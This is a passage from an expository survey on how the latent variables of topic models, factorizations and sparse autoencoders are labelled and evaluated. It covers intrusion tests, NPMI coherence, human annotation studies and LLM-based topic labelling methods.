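Lau, Grieser and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Labelling of Topic Models*, took candidate labels from the top words and from the titles of Wikipedia articles containing those words, then ranked them by how strongly they were associated with the topic's words. "Major League Baseball" would be an obvious candidate for this topic, but the top words alone don't make clear whether the topic is about the league or the people in it. The example documents that Hoyle and colleagues print are all biographies of players.

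### Labels written by language models

A language model can write a label from both words and documents. Hoyle and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the topic's 15 most probable words and seven documents, and it produced "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements". Three people with the same material wrote "Former MLB players", "American baseball league" and "Professional baseball facts and figures". (Some newer methods have a language model write the topics themselves as phrases or sentences, instead of labelling topics that already exist.)

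The choice of documents affects the label. In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine (2021) studied topics in tweets about Australian politics. Hoyle and colleagues credit them with the warning that reading only the highest-ranked documents can make a topic look too specific. For example, a topic on gun control might look like one on banning a particular rifle. Hoyle and colleagues therefore find the point where a topic's shares stop falling steeply and sample documents at random from above it, favouring those with larger shares.

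Khandelwal (2025), in *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling*, compared several ways of choosing which keywords and document summaries to give a language model when it labels a topic. Some favoured the topic's dominant themes and others its diversity. She also proposed measuring how well a label represents the meaning of all the documents in a topic, which is better than checking only the top words. But a measure that uses only documents inside the topic may give high scores to labels that are too broad. For example, "sports" represents every article in a baseball topic to some degree, but it also fits thousands of articles outside the topic.

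Comparing machine-written labels with an expert's can be misleading too. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) did this for topics in judgments of the Italian Supreme Court, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The models' scores differed little. A Llama model had the highest F1 score for labels, but the researchers were dissatisfied with it because it often wrote a summary instead of the short label they had asked for. Even a perfect score would show only that the machine and the expert wrote similar labels. That is evidence that a label is plausible, but not that it fits the documents the topic model assigns to the topic.

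### The intrusion tests

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether topics make sense to people. In one, word intrusion, people see six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. For example, most people would pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow.

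A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the intruder. Random guessing would give about 0.17. In one topic from *New York Times* articles, the top words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight people picked "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, so at most one found the real intruder.

The topic-intrusion test concerns documents. People see a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is a random topic with a low share. The score, called topic log odds, is

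average over people of [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(chosen topic)],

where θ is a topic's share of the document. The highest possible score is 0. Suppose an article has shares of 0.74 for baseball, 0.12 for biography, 0.08 for cities and 0.01 for the intruder. If six of eight people pick the intruder and two pick cities, the score is 2 × ln(0.01/0.08) / 8 = −0.52. If the two had picked baseball instead, it would be −1.08. Rejecting a topic therefore lowers the score more when the model gives that topic a larger share.

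Chang and colleagues used 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They trained three models on each collection: LDA, the older probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), and the correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Each model had 50, 100 or 150 topics. They removed proper nouns after early trials showed that people needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to do well.

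The correlated topic model usually did best on held-out likelihood, a standard measure of the probability that a trained model gives to documents left out of its training. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, for example, its average log probability per word was −7.387, compared with −7.427 for LDA, which makes each word about 4% more probable on average. But its topics did worst in the human tests, while LDA usually had the highest model precision. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision.

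Likelihood may not reflect such differences because it depends only on the total probability of each word. If "hit" has a probability of 0.02 in a topic that makes up half of a document, that topic contributes 0.01 to the total. In another model, two topics that each make up a quarter of the document and give "hit" the same probability together contribute 0.01 as well. The prediction is the same, but the second model splits baseball into two topics that a reader may struggle to tell apart.

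The result doesn't mean that better prediction always makes topics worse. For LDA and pLSI, the topic-intrusion scores hardly changed with the number of topics. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the word test may disadvantage the correlated model, because an intruder may come from a closely related topic. For example, "inning" would be harder to spot among words about football than among words about painting.

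The topic-intrusion test can also miss a topic that the model wrongly assigns to a document. Suppose the model gives baseball the third-largest share of an article about a basketball player, and the intruder is a topic about railways. Most people will pick railways, so the model will score well on the article even though the article isn't about baseball.

### Coherence scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The usual choice is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

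NPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / [−log p(a, b)].

The numerator of NPMI is the PMI that Sánchez and colleagues used to choose rules. The probabilities come from a large reference collection, where p(a, b) is the share of short stretches of text that contain both words. Suppose "league" occurs in 200 of 10,000 ten-word stretches, "baseball" in 100, and both in 50. Their NPMI is ln 25 / −ln 0.005, or about 0.61. NPMI is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that occur only together. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

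Lau, Newman and Baldwin found in 2014 that such scores correlated positively with human ratings and intrusion results, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. NPMI then became the standard way to show that a new model improved on older ones. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically tested that claim with people.

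The 2014 evidence came from older models, whose topics looked different. Hoyle and colleagues trained LDA and a neural model called D-VAE on Wikipedia and calculated NPMI over each topic's top five words. Some of the highest-scoring topics were:

| Model | Top five words | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | station, line, bridge, railway, trains | 0.274 |
| LDA | tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone, depression | 0.394 |
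| D-VAE | tropical, landfall, cyclone, utc, weakening | 0.446 |
| D-VAE | spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae | 0.456 |

The average NPMI over all topics was 0.156 for LDA and 0.256 for D-VAE. Yet many more people would recognise the railway topic than the one about fungi. NPMI still favours rare words like "basidia" (spore-bearing cells), as PMI favours rare relations. Two words that each occur only once, in the same stretch of text, have the maximum NPMI of 1.

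Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with D-VAE and another neural model, using articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. People did the word-intrusion test and rated topics on a three-point scale. In some cases, one model was better by NPMI but the human results showed no clear winner. They also give a theoretical reason to distrust such scores. Many neural topic models use word representations that already encode which words occur together, so they can produce high-scoring lists without helping anyone understand the collection.

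Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Only 28% of the relevant papers stated which reference collection they used, and several counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document. No one had compared that version of the score with human judgements.

Doogan and Buntine tested coherence scores on tweets about Australian politics, a specialized collection closer to what many social scientists study with topic models. They trained LDA and a model designed for short texts on the tweets. Four experts saw the top ten words of each topic and wrote a label, or "NA" if they couldn't think of one. Each expert wrote 780 entries. Doogan and Buntine asked for actual labels because people are bad at estimating whether they could do a task. For two 60-topic models, two of the experts also read the 30 most representative tweets for each topic, labelled every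 tweet, and then labelled the set as a whole.

Doogan and Buntine conclude that, for some specialized collections, coherence scores may not identify the most suitable model or the best number of topics. They do not deny that earlier studies found correlations between these scores and human ratings, but they object that those studies used tasks unlike the ones researchers actually do with topics.

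Despite this criticism, Adhya and Sanyal (2025), in *S2WTM*, still chose their neural model's settings on each of seven datasets by maximizing NPMI. They justify the measure by its strong correlation with human judgement, and also report other tests, including performance on practical tasks. However, choosing settings to maximize NPMI makes a high NPMI weaker evidence that the topics are good.

Even if NPMI matched human ratings perfectly, it would not measure how well topics fit the documents they are assigned to. It is calculated only from a topic's top words and a reference collection, so shuffling which documents have which topics would not change any score.

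### What readers add to the words

Coherence scores are based on the assumption that a list of words means the same thing to everyone. Hingmire and colleagues tested this with 36 people and 15 LDA topics, five from each of three collections: papers on language technology, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and online questions about software design. Participants saw a topic's 25 most probable words but no documents. They wrote a label, explained it, and rated their agreement with ten statements, such as "This topic is easy to label".

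The word list for one Senate topic began with "freedom", "religious", "american", "history" and "rights", and included "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One person labelled it "Religious Freedom in American Government" and doubted that the words about Cuba belonged. Another labelled it "Spanish-American War" and was puzzled by the words about religion.

Hingmire and colleagues explain such differences by anchoring and adjustment, which psychologists have also found in other judgements made under uncertainty. A reader forms a first idea from a few words that stand out, then adjusts it to fit the rest. The adjustment is often too small, so the starting point has a large effect on the label. Here the first person started from the top two words, and the second from words about Cuba.

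When labelling a topic from its list of words, some readers gave more weight to the first words, and one said they might have chosen a different label if a certain abbreviation had been at the top. Others relied on subjects they knew. One person who had taken a university course called "Operating Systems" gave that label to a list about threads and locks, while another labelled the same list as database management.

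Current events also influenced the labels. In 2024, when the study took place, one person labelled a topic about Russia and foreign policy "Ukraine and Russian Conflict", explaining that the words related to the current war. The researchers had told participants that the speeches were from 2015 to 2017. The label may fit some of the speeches, since the conflict began in 2014, but the reader based it on later events. Another person called a topic about Zika, Ebola and Planned Parenthood "African Aid", although the Zika epidemic of those years was mainly in the Americas.

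A language model's coherence ratings did not reveal these differences. When Hingmire and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo about the task and the data, it rated the topics about freedom and student loans both 3 out of 3. But people's ratings of the ten statements had a reliability of 0.96 for student loans and only 0.45 for freedom, the lowest of all 15 topics. No correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was statistically significant. However, 15 topics are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model.

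Hingmire and colleagues argue that disagreement does not always count against a topic. Consistent labels may be important in a study of laws, while a study of poetry may benefit from several readings. They propose "topic cards" that record who interpreted each topic, for what purpose and why, which would let readers challenge a label like "Classical MT". Some disagreements can be settled more directly by reading the documents. If the speeches with the largest shares of the freedom topic concern religious liberty, "Spanish-American War" is an unfaithful label, even if it seemed reasonable from the topic's words.

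### ProxAnn

Hoyle and colleagues built the documents into the ProxAnn test. It follows the way social scientists often work, forming categories from some documents and then applying them to others. Each participant works on one topic in three steps:

1. They read the topic's 15 most probable words and seven example documents, and write a label.
2. They read seven new documents and rate how well each fits the label, from 1 to 5. These documents range from high to low shares of the topic, and one has a share near zero.
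3. They rank the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

To filter out careless answers, the researchers slipped a review of kitchen sponges into the ranking.

The study covered three models with 50 topics each: LDA in a 20-year-old implementation called MALLET, CTM, and BERTopic, which clusters documents by numerical representations of their text. The researchers used separate versions of each model for the Wikipedia articles and for 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills. They reused LDA and CTM models from a 2022 study and trained BERTopic themselves. They tested eight topics per model on each dataset, 48 in all, and recruited at least four people for each topic.

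They measured agreement between people with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, ranking | Bills, fit | Bills, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (MALLET) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

To check the task itself, the researchers built six groups of documents from existing Wikipedia categories. Agreement on these was 0.80 for fit and 0.86 for ranking, so low agreement on some topics probably reflects the topics rather than unclear instructions. They still advise against using α to compare models, because it varies a lot between topics and can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

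The main score is the match between people's judgements and the model's shares. For the baseball topic, the seven new documents were:

| Article | Topic's share | Average fit, people | Fit, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Lieber (baseball) | 0.74 | 5.00 | 3.97 |
| Johnny Evers (baseball) | 0.61 | 5.00 | 4.37 |
| Bobo Holloman (baseball) | 0.49 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Barry Bonds (baseball) | 0.37 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
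| Anthony Davis (basketball) | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1879 Navy football team | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge (wrestler) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kendall's τ compares two rankings across every pair of items, here 21 pairs. Of these, 14 have the same order in people's average ratings as in the model's shares, none have the opposite order, and seven are tied in people's ratings. With the usual correction for ties, τ is 14/√(21 × 14), or about 0.82, which is high for this study.

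The researchers then checked whether NPMI puts topics in the same order as the scores based on human judgements. With the fit ratings, the correlation was −0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the bills. With people's rankings, it was −0.18 and −0.02. For comparison, they measured how closely the topic order from each person's scores matched the order from everyone else's. On the fit ratings, this gave 0.41 on Wikipedia but only 0.09 on the bills.

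The Wikipedia result is therefore strong evidence against NPMI, since people agreed with one another and NPMI did not match their judgments. The result of 0.01 on the bills is weaker evidence, because people hardly agreed with one another there. When the researchers recorded only whether a topic had the largest share of a document, people's agreement on the bills rose to 0.33, while NPMI's correlation was −0.03.

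On Wikipedia, the shares from LDA, the older model, matched people's judgements best, followed by those from CTM and then BERTopic. Several BERTopic topics correlated negatively with the judgements. On the bills, CTM came first. BERTopic did better when the researchers turned both the ratings and the shares into yes-or-no answers, perhaps because it is a clustering method. The researchers conclude that LDA does at least as well as its modern equivalents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) also describes MALLET's LDA as still considered better than neural topic models.

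The researchers also gave the task to language models. For each model, they estimated the probability that its answers were at least as close to the group's as a randomly chosen person's. When judging the fit of individual documents, GPT-4o-mini was comparable to a single person, scoring 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.65 on the bills. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.22 and 0.30. The researchers had to combine people who worked on different topics into artificial annotators for this comparison, because each participant had read just seven documents.

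Language models did less well at ranking whole topics. On the fit ratings, Qwen-2.5-72B's correlation with people was 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.22 for the bills, while GPT-4o-mini's was 0.22 and 0.31. These correlations are low, but people also did badly by the same standard. One language model also replaces only one person, so it can't show disagreement among several people, which Hoyle and colleagues note is a strong sign of a bad topic.

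A low τ does not always mean serious disagreement. On the baseball topic, GPT-4o-mini's τ with people was 0.58, although both clearly separated the baseball players from everyone else. GPT-4o-mini must have ordered two pairs differently from people: the basketball player and the football team, and the basketball player and the wrestler. Its scores within each pair differ by less than 0.01. A more interesting difference is its low score for Bobo Holloman, a less prominent player. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that it based this score on notable achievements, as its own label implies. People whose labels did not imply this gave him a 5.

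### When the words are clear but the documents don't match

A coherent list of words with a label that everyone accepts can still misdescribe which documents the model assigns to a topic. Even when the words and label stay the same, the label's precision and recall depend on the threshold, the share of the topic above which an article counts as part of it. With a threshold of 0.3, the baseball label has perfect precision and recall for the seven articles above. A threshold of 0.2 adds the basketball player to the topic, and recall falls to 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 leaves out two of the four baseball players, and precision falls to 0.5.

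A topic's share of an article is also easy to misread. The baseball topic has a 0.37 share of the article on Barry Bonds, but people rated the article's fit a perfect 5. A reader will take "baseball" to mean that an article either is or isn't about baseball, whereas the model divides the article's words among several topics, some of which may cover statistics or biography, for example.

Sometimes a topic's share of a document doesn't match how well people think the topic fits it, even when the topic has a sensible label. People agreed well about one LDA topic whose words included species, shark, fish and birds, and most of their labels mentioned sharks. The topic's share was 1.00 in the article on the pyjama shark and 0.33 in the general article on fish, yet people rated its fit to both articles at 3 on average. Hoyle and colleagues say that LDA may assign a document entirely to one topic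 simply because no other topic fits better.

BERTopic produced the opposite problem in a topic with the words breed, horses, dogs and arabian, which people described as animal breeds. The articles on the Clumber Spaniel and the Carolina Marsh Tacky, a horse breed, both had shares of 1.00. The article on the Field Spaniel had a share of 0.34 and the one on a racehorse called Paynter had 0.17, although people rated both 4.57 out of 5. Adding up the shares to measure how much of the collection was about animal breeds would count these four articles as about two and a half.

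## Can the description be made part of the model?

A label written after training can misdescribe a topic, because the model learned the topic without the label. Before training, a designer can restrict the model's latent variables to forms people can read, or even make a rule or a sentence one of its parameters. The description is then true of the latent variable by construction, but the restriction may make the model fit the data less well.

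### Non-negative and sparse factors

The mildest restriction is to allow no negative numbers. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table X by the product FGᵀ, where no entry of F or G is below zero. A factor can therefore add to a prediction but can't cancel what another factor contributed. For example, the film score of 5 from earlier sections could not be the sum of −1 from one factor and 6 from another. Sparsity pushes most entries towards zero, so each factor involves only a few columns of the table.

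Even when factors must be non-negative, different factors can fit the data equally well. The user (1, 2) and the film (3, 1) give a score of 5, as do the user (1, 1.5) and the film (3.5, 1). The second pair comes from subtracting half of the user's first number from the second, and adding half of the film's second number to the first. Doing this to every user and film preserves every score, and no number becomes negative as long as each user's second number is at least half of the first.

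Chang and colleagues, who pointed out that a factor can raise diagnosis B and yet measure B − A, respond by writing the calculation of each factor into the model:

factor k = Σᵢ αᵢₖ × (count of diagnosis i ÷ its average count).

The weights αᵢₖ cannot be negative, which rules out B − A, and the prior pushes most of them towards zero. Diagnoses that belong to no factor go into a separate background rate. When Chang and colleagues fitted this model to the random counts in which the ordinary version had found structure, all 30 columns ended up in the background. A reader can also turn a statement about a factor into an exact statement about diagnoses, although the factor still has no name. If factor 1 has weights of 2 for A and 1 for B, "factor 1 is above 3" means that 2A + B is above 3, with both counts relative to their averages.

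### The Mind the Gap Model

Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, put small logical formulas inside a clustering model for yes-or-no data. Their Mind the Gap Model assumes that the data arose in four steps:

1. Each feature joins one group, and each group receives a formula, either "and" or "or".
2. Each group is either important or unimportant for telling clusters apart.
3. Each group receives a probability of being present in each cluster. For an unimportant group, these probabilities come from a distribution with one peak. For an important group, they come from a distribution with a low peak and a high peak.
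4. Each observation joins a cluster, whose probabilities determine which groups are present. All the features of an absent group are "no". If an "and" group is present, all its features are "yes", and if an "or" group is present, at least one is.

The gap in the name is the space between the two peaks. A group with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90 in three clusters clearly separates the third cluster from the others. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.90 cover the same range but give no obvious way to divide the clusters. Fitting starts with each feature in its own group, tries merging groups, and keeps the merges that improve a bound on the probability of the data.

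Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 400 cartoon faces in three clusters: winter, student and vacation. The model described vacation faces as having "hat or sunglasses" and winter faces as having "earmuffs or scarf or smile", while silly glasses and pencils each marked the students. It did not use face colour, which does not differ between clusters. Kim and colleagues designed the winter faces to tend to have earmuffs and scarves, but they mention no such tendency to smile. The formula describes the fitted group exactly, but it may still include a feature that had no part in defining the cluster.

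An exact formula can also be too long to help. The model reduced 147 recipe ingredients to three important groups, but for 58 diagnoses of patients with autism, the groups were so large that Kim and colleagues show only two diagnoses from each. In a pilot study, three domain experts tried to summarise parts of the autism data using a spreadsheet, ordinary clusters and the new model's clusters. All three found the spreadsheet impossible to summarise in five minutes. One strictly preferred the new model, another was satisfied with both kinds of cluster, and the third liked the new model's brevity but worried that "it may lose some information". Three people are too few to establish a preference, and the study did not test whether their summaries were correct.

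### Pulling factors towards rules

Doctors and biologists often need more detail than a list of features, such as the range of blood pressure that a factor covers. Mihelčić and Miettinen (2022), in *Finding Rule-Interpretable Non-Negative Data Representation*, therefore start from rules that another program has already learned, and divide them into one set per factor. They then fit the factorization by minimising

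‖X − FGᵀ‖² + λ‖F − F̃‖²,

where F̃ has a row for each patient and a column for each factor. An entry of F̃ is 1 if at least one of the factor's rules covers the patient, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures the fit to the data, and λ sets how strongly the second term pulls the factors towards the rules.

A more flexible version replaces the second term with λ‖A − FᵀP‖², where P records which patients each rule covers and A records how many of those patients each factor should include. This version checks only totals, so the penalty can be zero even when a factor omits a patient it should include. For example, if a rule covers three patients who should each have a value of 1, the values 0, 1 and 2 give the same total. Overlapping rules make such substitutions harder, because the same values must satisfy several totals.

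Mihelčić and Miettinen measured the loss of fit. The table compares ordinary non-negative factorization with the first, stricter objective. They used rules for predicting a class on the first two datasets, and redescriptions, which describe the same rows in more than one way, on the other two.

| Dataset | Data error, ordinary | Data error, with rules | Rule mismatch, ordinary | Rule mismatch, with rules |
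|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.42% | 4.95% | 140% | 20% |
| Sports articles | 1.69% | 4.48% | 119% | 19% |
| Gene functions | 5.45% | 6.10% | 185% | 14% |
| News articles | 37.12% | 51.50% | 111% | 48% |

Mihelčić and Miettinen convert the factors to ones and zeros before calculating the mismatch, so the square of the mismatch is the number of wrong entries divided by the number of ones the rules require (the ones in F̃). For heart disease, this ratio is nearly 2 for the ordinary factors and about 1/25 for the constrained factors. The ordinary method had no access to the rules, so it could not fit its factors to them.

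Enforcing the rules raises the data error almost twelvefold for heart disease, though from a very low level, and by only an eighth for gene functions. Part of the variation reflects how strongly Mihelčić and Miettinen chose to enforce the rules. The data error measures how poorly the model reproduces the table it was fitted to, and the accuracy of predictions for new patients might fall by more or less.

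### Sentences as parameters

Rules and formulas can only use features that are already in the data. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, build models whose parameters include English sentences, or strictly predicates, such as "discusses the U.S. Election". A language model reads a text and a predicate and judges whether the predicate is true of the text. This turns the predicate φ into a feature, written [φ](x), which is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The probability of each text x in the collection is then

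p(x) ∝ exp(Σₖ wₖ[φₖ](x)),

where wₖ is the weight of predicate k. In one of their examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. A Spanish text about football is then e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as an English text about cooking. Zhong and colleagues use the same formula to follow trends, with weights that change over time. To classify texts, they put the 0-or-1 features into a logistic regression instead.

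In clustering, each cluster has one predicate and gives equal probability to every text that satisfies it. A background cluster, which gives equal probability to every text in the collection, holds any text that satisfies none of the predicates. Suppose the collection has five texts and the model may use two predicates.

| Text | About sport | About politics | About baking | Reports an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
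| 1. United won the cup on penalties. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. The sprinter broke her own record. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Parliament passed the budget. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. The minister opened a football stadium. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Bake the loaf for forty minutes. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The descriptions "about sport" and "about politics" give each of the first four texts a probability of 1/2 in its cluster and leave the fifth in the background, where its probability is 1/5. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms, 4 ln 2 + ln 5 = 4.38. "Reports an event" and "about baking" together cover all five texts, but they give the first four a probability of only 1/4 each, and the loss is 4 ln 4 = 5.55. The narrower pair has the lower loss even though it leaves a text out.

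Nobody can try every possible sentence, and a sentence can't be improved by small numerical steps. Zhong and colleagues therefore let a vector stand in for each predicate during part of the search. They represent every text as a vector of length 1 and replace the yes-or-no answer with the dot product of the two vectors. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start each predicate's vector at the vector of a random text, then alternate between assigning texts to clusters and adjusting the vectors to reduce the loss.
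2. Sort a sample of texts by their dot products with one of the vectors, and ask a language model what kind of text comes late in the list.
3. Test the language model's suggestions on the texts, and keep those whose yes-or-no answers correlate best with the dot products.
4. Find the predicate that the model would miss least, and repeat the process for that one.

Suppose the first vector's dot products with the five texts are 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The answers for "about sport" correlate with these numbers at 0.92 and those for "reports an event" at 0.55, so "about sport" ranks higher.

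Zhong and colleagues tested the method on five collections with known categories. They matched each learned predicate with a category and calculated the F1 score, which averaged 0.64. Without the vectors the average was 0.56, and without the repeated refinement it was 0.53. Showing a language model sample texts and asking it for predicates gave 0.27. A topic model scored 0.43. K-means, a standard clustering method that gives its clusters no descriptions, scored 0.65, so having a sentence for every cluster barely lowered the average score on these collections.

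The sentences can also express things that a list of words does not. In a collection of requests to ChatGPT, one LDA topic began "ar prompt description detailed". Zhong and colleagues had to read its documents to discover that people were asking for prompts for an image generator. Their method described such a cluster as "requesting graphic design prompts". But it also produced clusters with overlapping descriptions and some subclusters that did not belong under their parent. Checking about 100 candidate predicates against 1,024 dialogues took around 100,000 calls to a language model.

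*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) extends the idea to a model whose parameters are a passage of text. Training typically produces text that describes the pattern in the data.

### Asking a language model for topics directly

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) does without a statistical model. It gives GPT-4 a document and the list of topics so far, and GPT-4 chooses a topic from the list or adds a new one. Each topic has a label and a one-sentence description. After merging duplicates and removing rare topics, the method uses GPT-3.5-turbo to assign topics to documents and support each assignment with a quotation.

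Pham and colleagues compared the assignments with human categories using a purity score, which is near 1 when the two groupings match closely. On Wikipedia articles, TopicGPT scored 0.74 and LDA scored 0.64 with the same number of topics. On congressional bills, they scored 0.57 and 0.52. The list of topics is less stable than the assignments. Shuffling the documents used to generate topics for the bills raised the number of topics from 79 to 118, but the purity between the old and new assignments was 0.70, compared with 0.64 between repeated runs of LDA.

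*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a method that looks for ideas more specific than topics. It condenses each text into short bullet points, clusters them, and asks a language model for patterns within each cluster. Each resulting concept comes with a question for deciding which texts belong to it. On a set of social media posts, BERTopic produced the topic "women, power, female", while one of LLooM's concepts was "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with the question of whether a post challenges traditional gender roles or expectations. A language model answers on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a threshold turns the answers into yes or no. LLooM can then run again on texts that match no concept, or that match only concepts so general that they fit at least half of the collection.

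Neither system has the two distributions of a standard topic model. TopicGPT can assign an article both "baseball" and "biography", but it can't represent the article as 70% one and 30% the other. Without word probabilities, neither system can calculate how probable an unseen document is, so they can't be compared with LDA on held-out likelihood. The model of Zhong and colleagues does have a likelihood, but it covers only texts already in the collection. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff, in which a language model's themes may capture sentiment and other information beyond word frequencies but are harder to handle mathematically than LDA's topics.

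Some later methods restore the distributions. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) argues that yes-or-no assignments cannot represent uncertainty about topics. Its method gives a language model a document and an instruction about themes, records the probabilities of the next word, and trains a topic model to reproduce them. Each document then has its own mixture of topics. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topics from the features of sparse autoencoders and also keeps a weight for each topic in each document. In its evaluation, GPT-4.1 repeatedly chose which of two models' topics better captured a document, and the resulting ranking agreed strongly with a human one. But both methods again represent a topic as a set of numbers, so any sentence about it is a summary that could be wrong.

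### Does the language model apply the sentence as a reader would?

When a predicate such as "about sport" defines a cluster, it cannot mislabel the cluster the way a description added afterward can. But the language model determines which texts satisfy the predicate, and a reader might classify them differently. Suppose the model classifies the text about the minister and the stadium as about sport and not politics. The sport cluster then has three texts, the politics cluster has one, and the loss rises from 4.38 to 4.91. That is still lower than the loss for "reports an event" and "about baking", and the correlation for "about sport" falls only from 0.92 to 0.89, so the search would probably keep the same predicates. A reader who saw only those predicates would expect to find the text about the minister under politics.

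Zhong and colleagues note that earlier work on classifiers with such features mostly measured accuracy, and so implicitly assumed that the language model understands the features as people do. Their own benchmark partly tests this assumption. For a collection of encyclopaedia entries, the method learned a predicate about film equivalent to the known category, but its F1 score was 0.91. Because the two mean the same thing, the remaining disagreement must come from how the language model and the people who made the dataset applied the idea. For schools, the score was 0.97.

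Lam and colleagues tested the point more directly, on subjective concepts. They measured agreement with κ, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's α. The language model's labels matched people's labels (κ = 0.63 and 0.645) about as closely as people's labels matched one another's (κ = 0.64). However, the model's precision was 0.70, so people rejected about three in ten of the texts it included. An analyst who used those labels could misestimate how common a concept is, unless omissions balanced the false inclusions.

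The assignments also depend on the language model. Pham and colleagues kept TopicGPT's 79 topics for the bills but replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for the assignments, and purity fell from 0.57 to 0.51. The sentences alone therefore don't determine the latent variable, and reproducing it also requires the same language model and instructions.

Readers can use TopicGPT's quotations to check whether a document contains the evidence for its topic, but the quotations don't show that the language model assigned the topic because of that evidence. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) defines a topic model as anything that produces readable topics and testable links between topics and documents. The paper concludes that researchers still have a poor understanding of how language models represent those links internally.

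### Should designers prefer models that need no explanation?

Like Rudin (2019), Chang and colleagues prefer models that are interpretable from the start. By this they mean that a reader can see how the model computes its outputs from the original variables, and that the latent variables mean something. They warn that proxy models are inexact and can mislead. An auditor who finds a suspicious formula in the Mind the Gap Model knows that the model uses it, but with a rule extracted from a matrix factorization, the auditor would first have to check whether the rule reflects the model.

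One reply is that the true structure of the data may have no short description. Suppose a group of patients take one of two drugs but never both. The formulas "and" and "or" can't express this, and the Mind the Gap Model allows each feature in only one group, so it can't combine formulas to exclude people who take both. It will still return clusters with exact formulas, and a reader could easily mistake these for a discovery about the patients when the choice of available formulas determined much of the result. Sentences can express far more than these formulas, but some differences, such as an author's rhythm, may be easy for a statistical model to detect and hard for anyone to put into a phrase.

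The near-tie between sentences and K-means does not settle this, because Zhong and colleagues used collections whose categories already had names, where a model made of sentences should do well. They chose these collections because they needed known answers for scoring. The news articles in Mihelčić and Miettinen's tests are a less favourable case. Even after the data error had risen from 37% to 52%, the factors still matched the rules less closely than on the other three datasets in the table.

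A designer can check for this problem by fitting an unrestricted model to the same data. If the two models fit new data about equally well, the designer has little reason to give up the readable one. If the unrestricted model fits much better, the designer can examine the texts or patients that the readable model fits worst to find what its vocabulary lacks.

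## Can language models describe the latent features found in neural networks?

A designer has to put formulas or sentences into a model before training it, and the builders of large language models don't do this. These models turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector and change it layer by layer. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers stand for. Some describe single neurons, which are coordinates inside the network, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the vectors of the first. There are too many features to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions.

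### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, each feature of a network corresponds to a direction, and a network can have more features than its vectors have coordinates because only a few are active at once. The autoencoder takes a vector x from one layer and calculates

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

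In the first line, f typically sets negative numbers to zero, so z is a list of activations, one for each feature, and none is negative. The second line rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation and adding up the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as the average of

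‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations.

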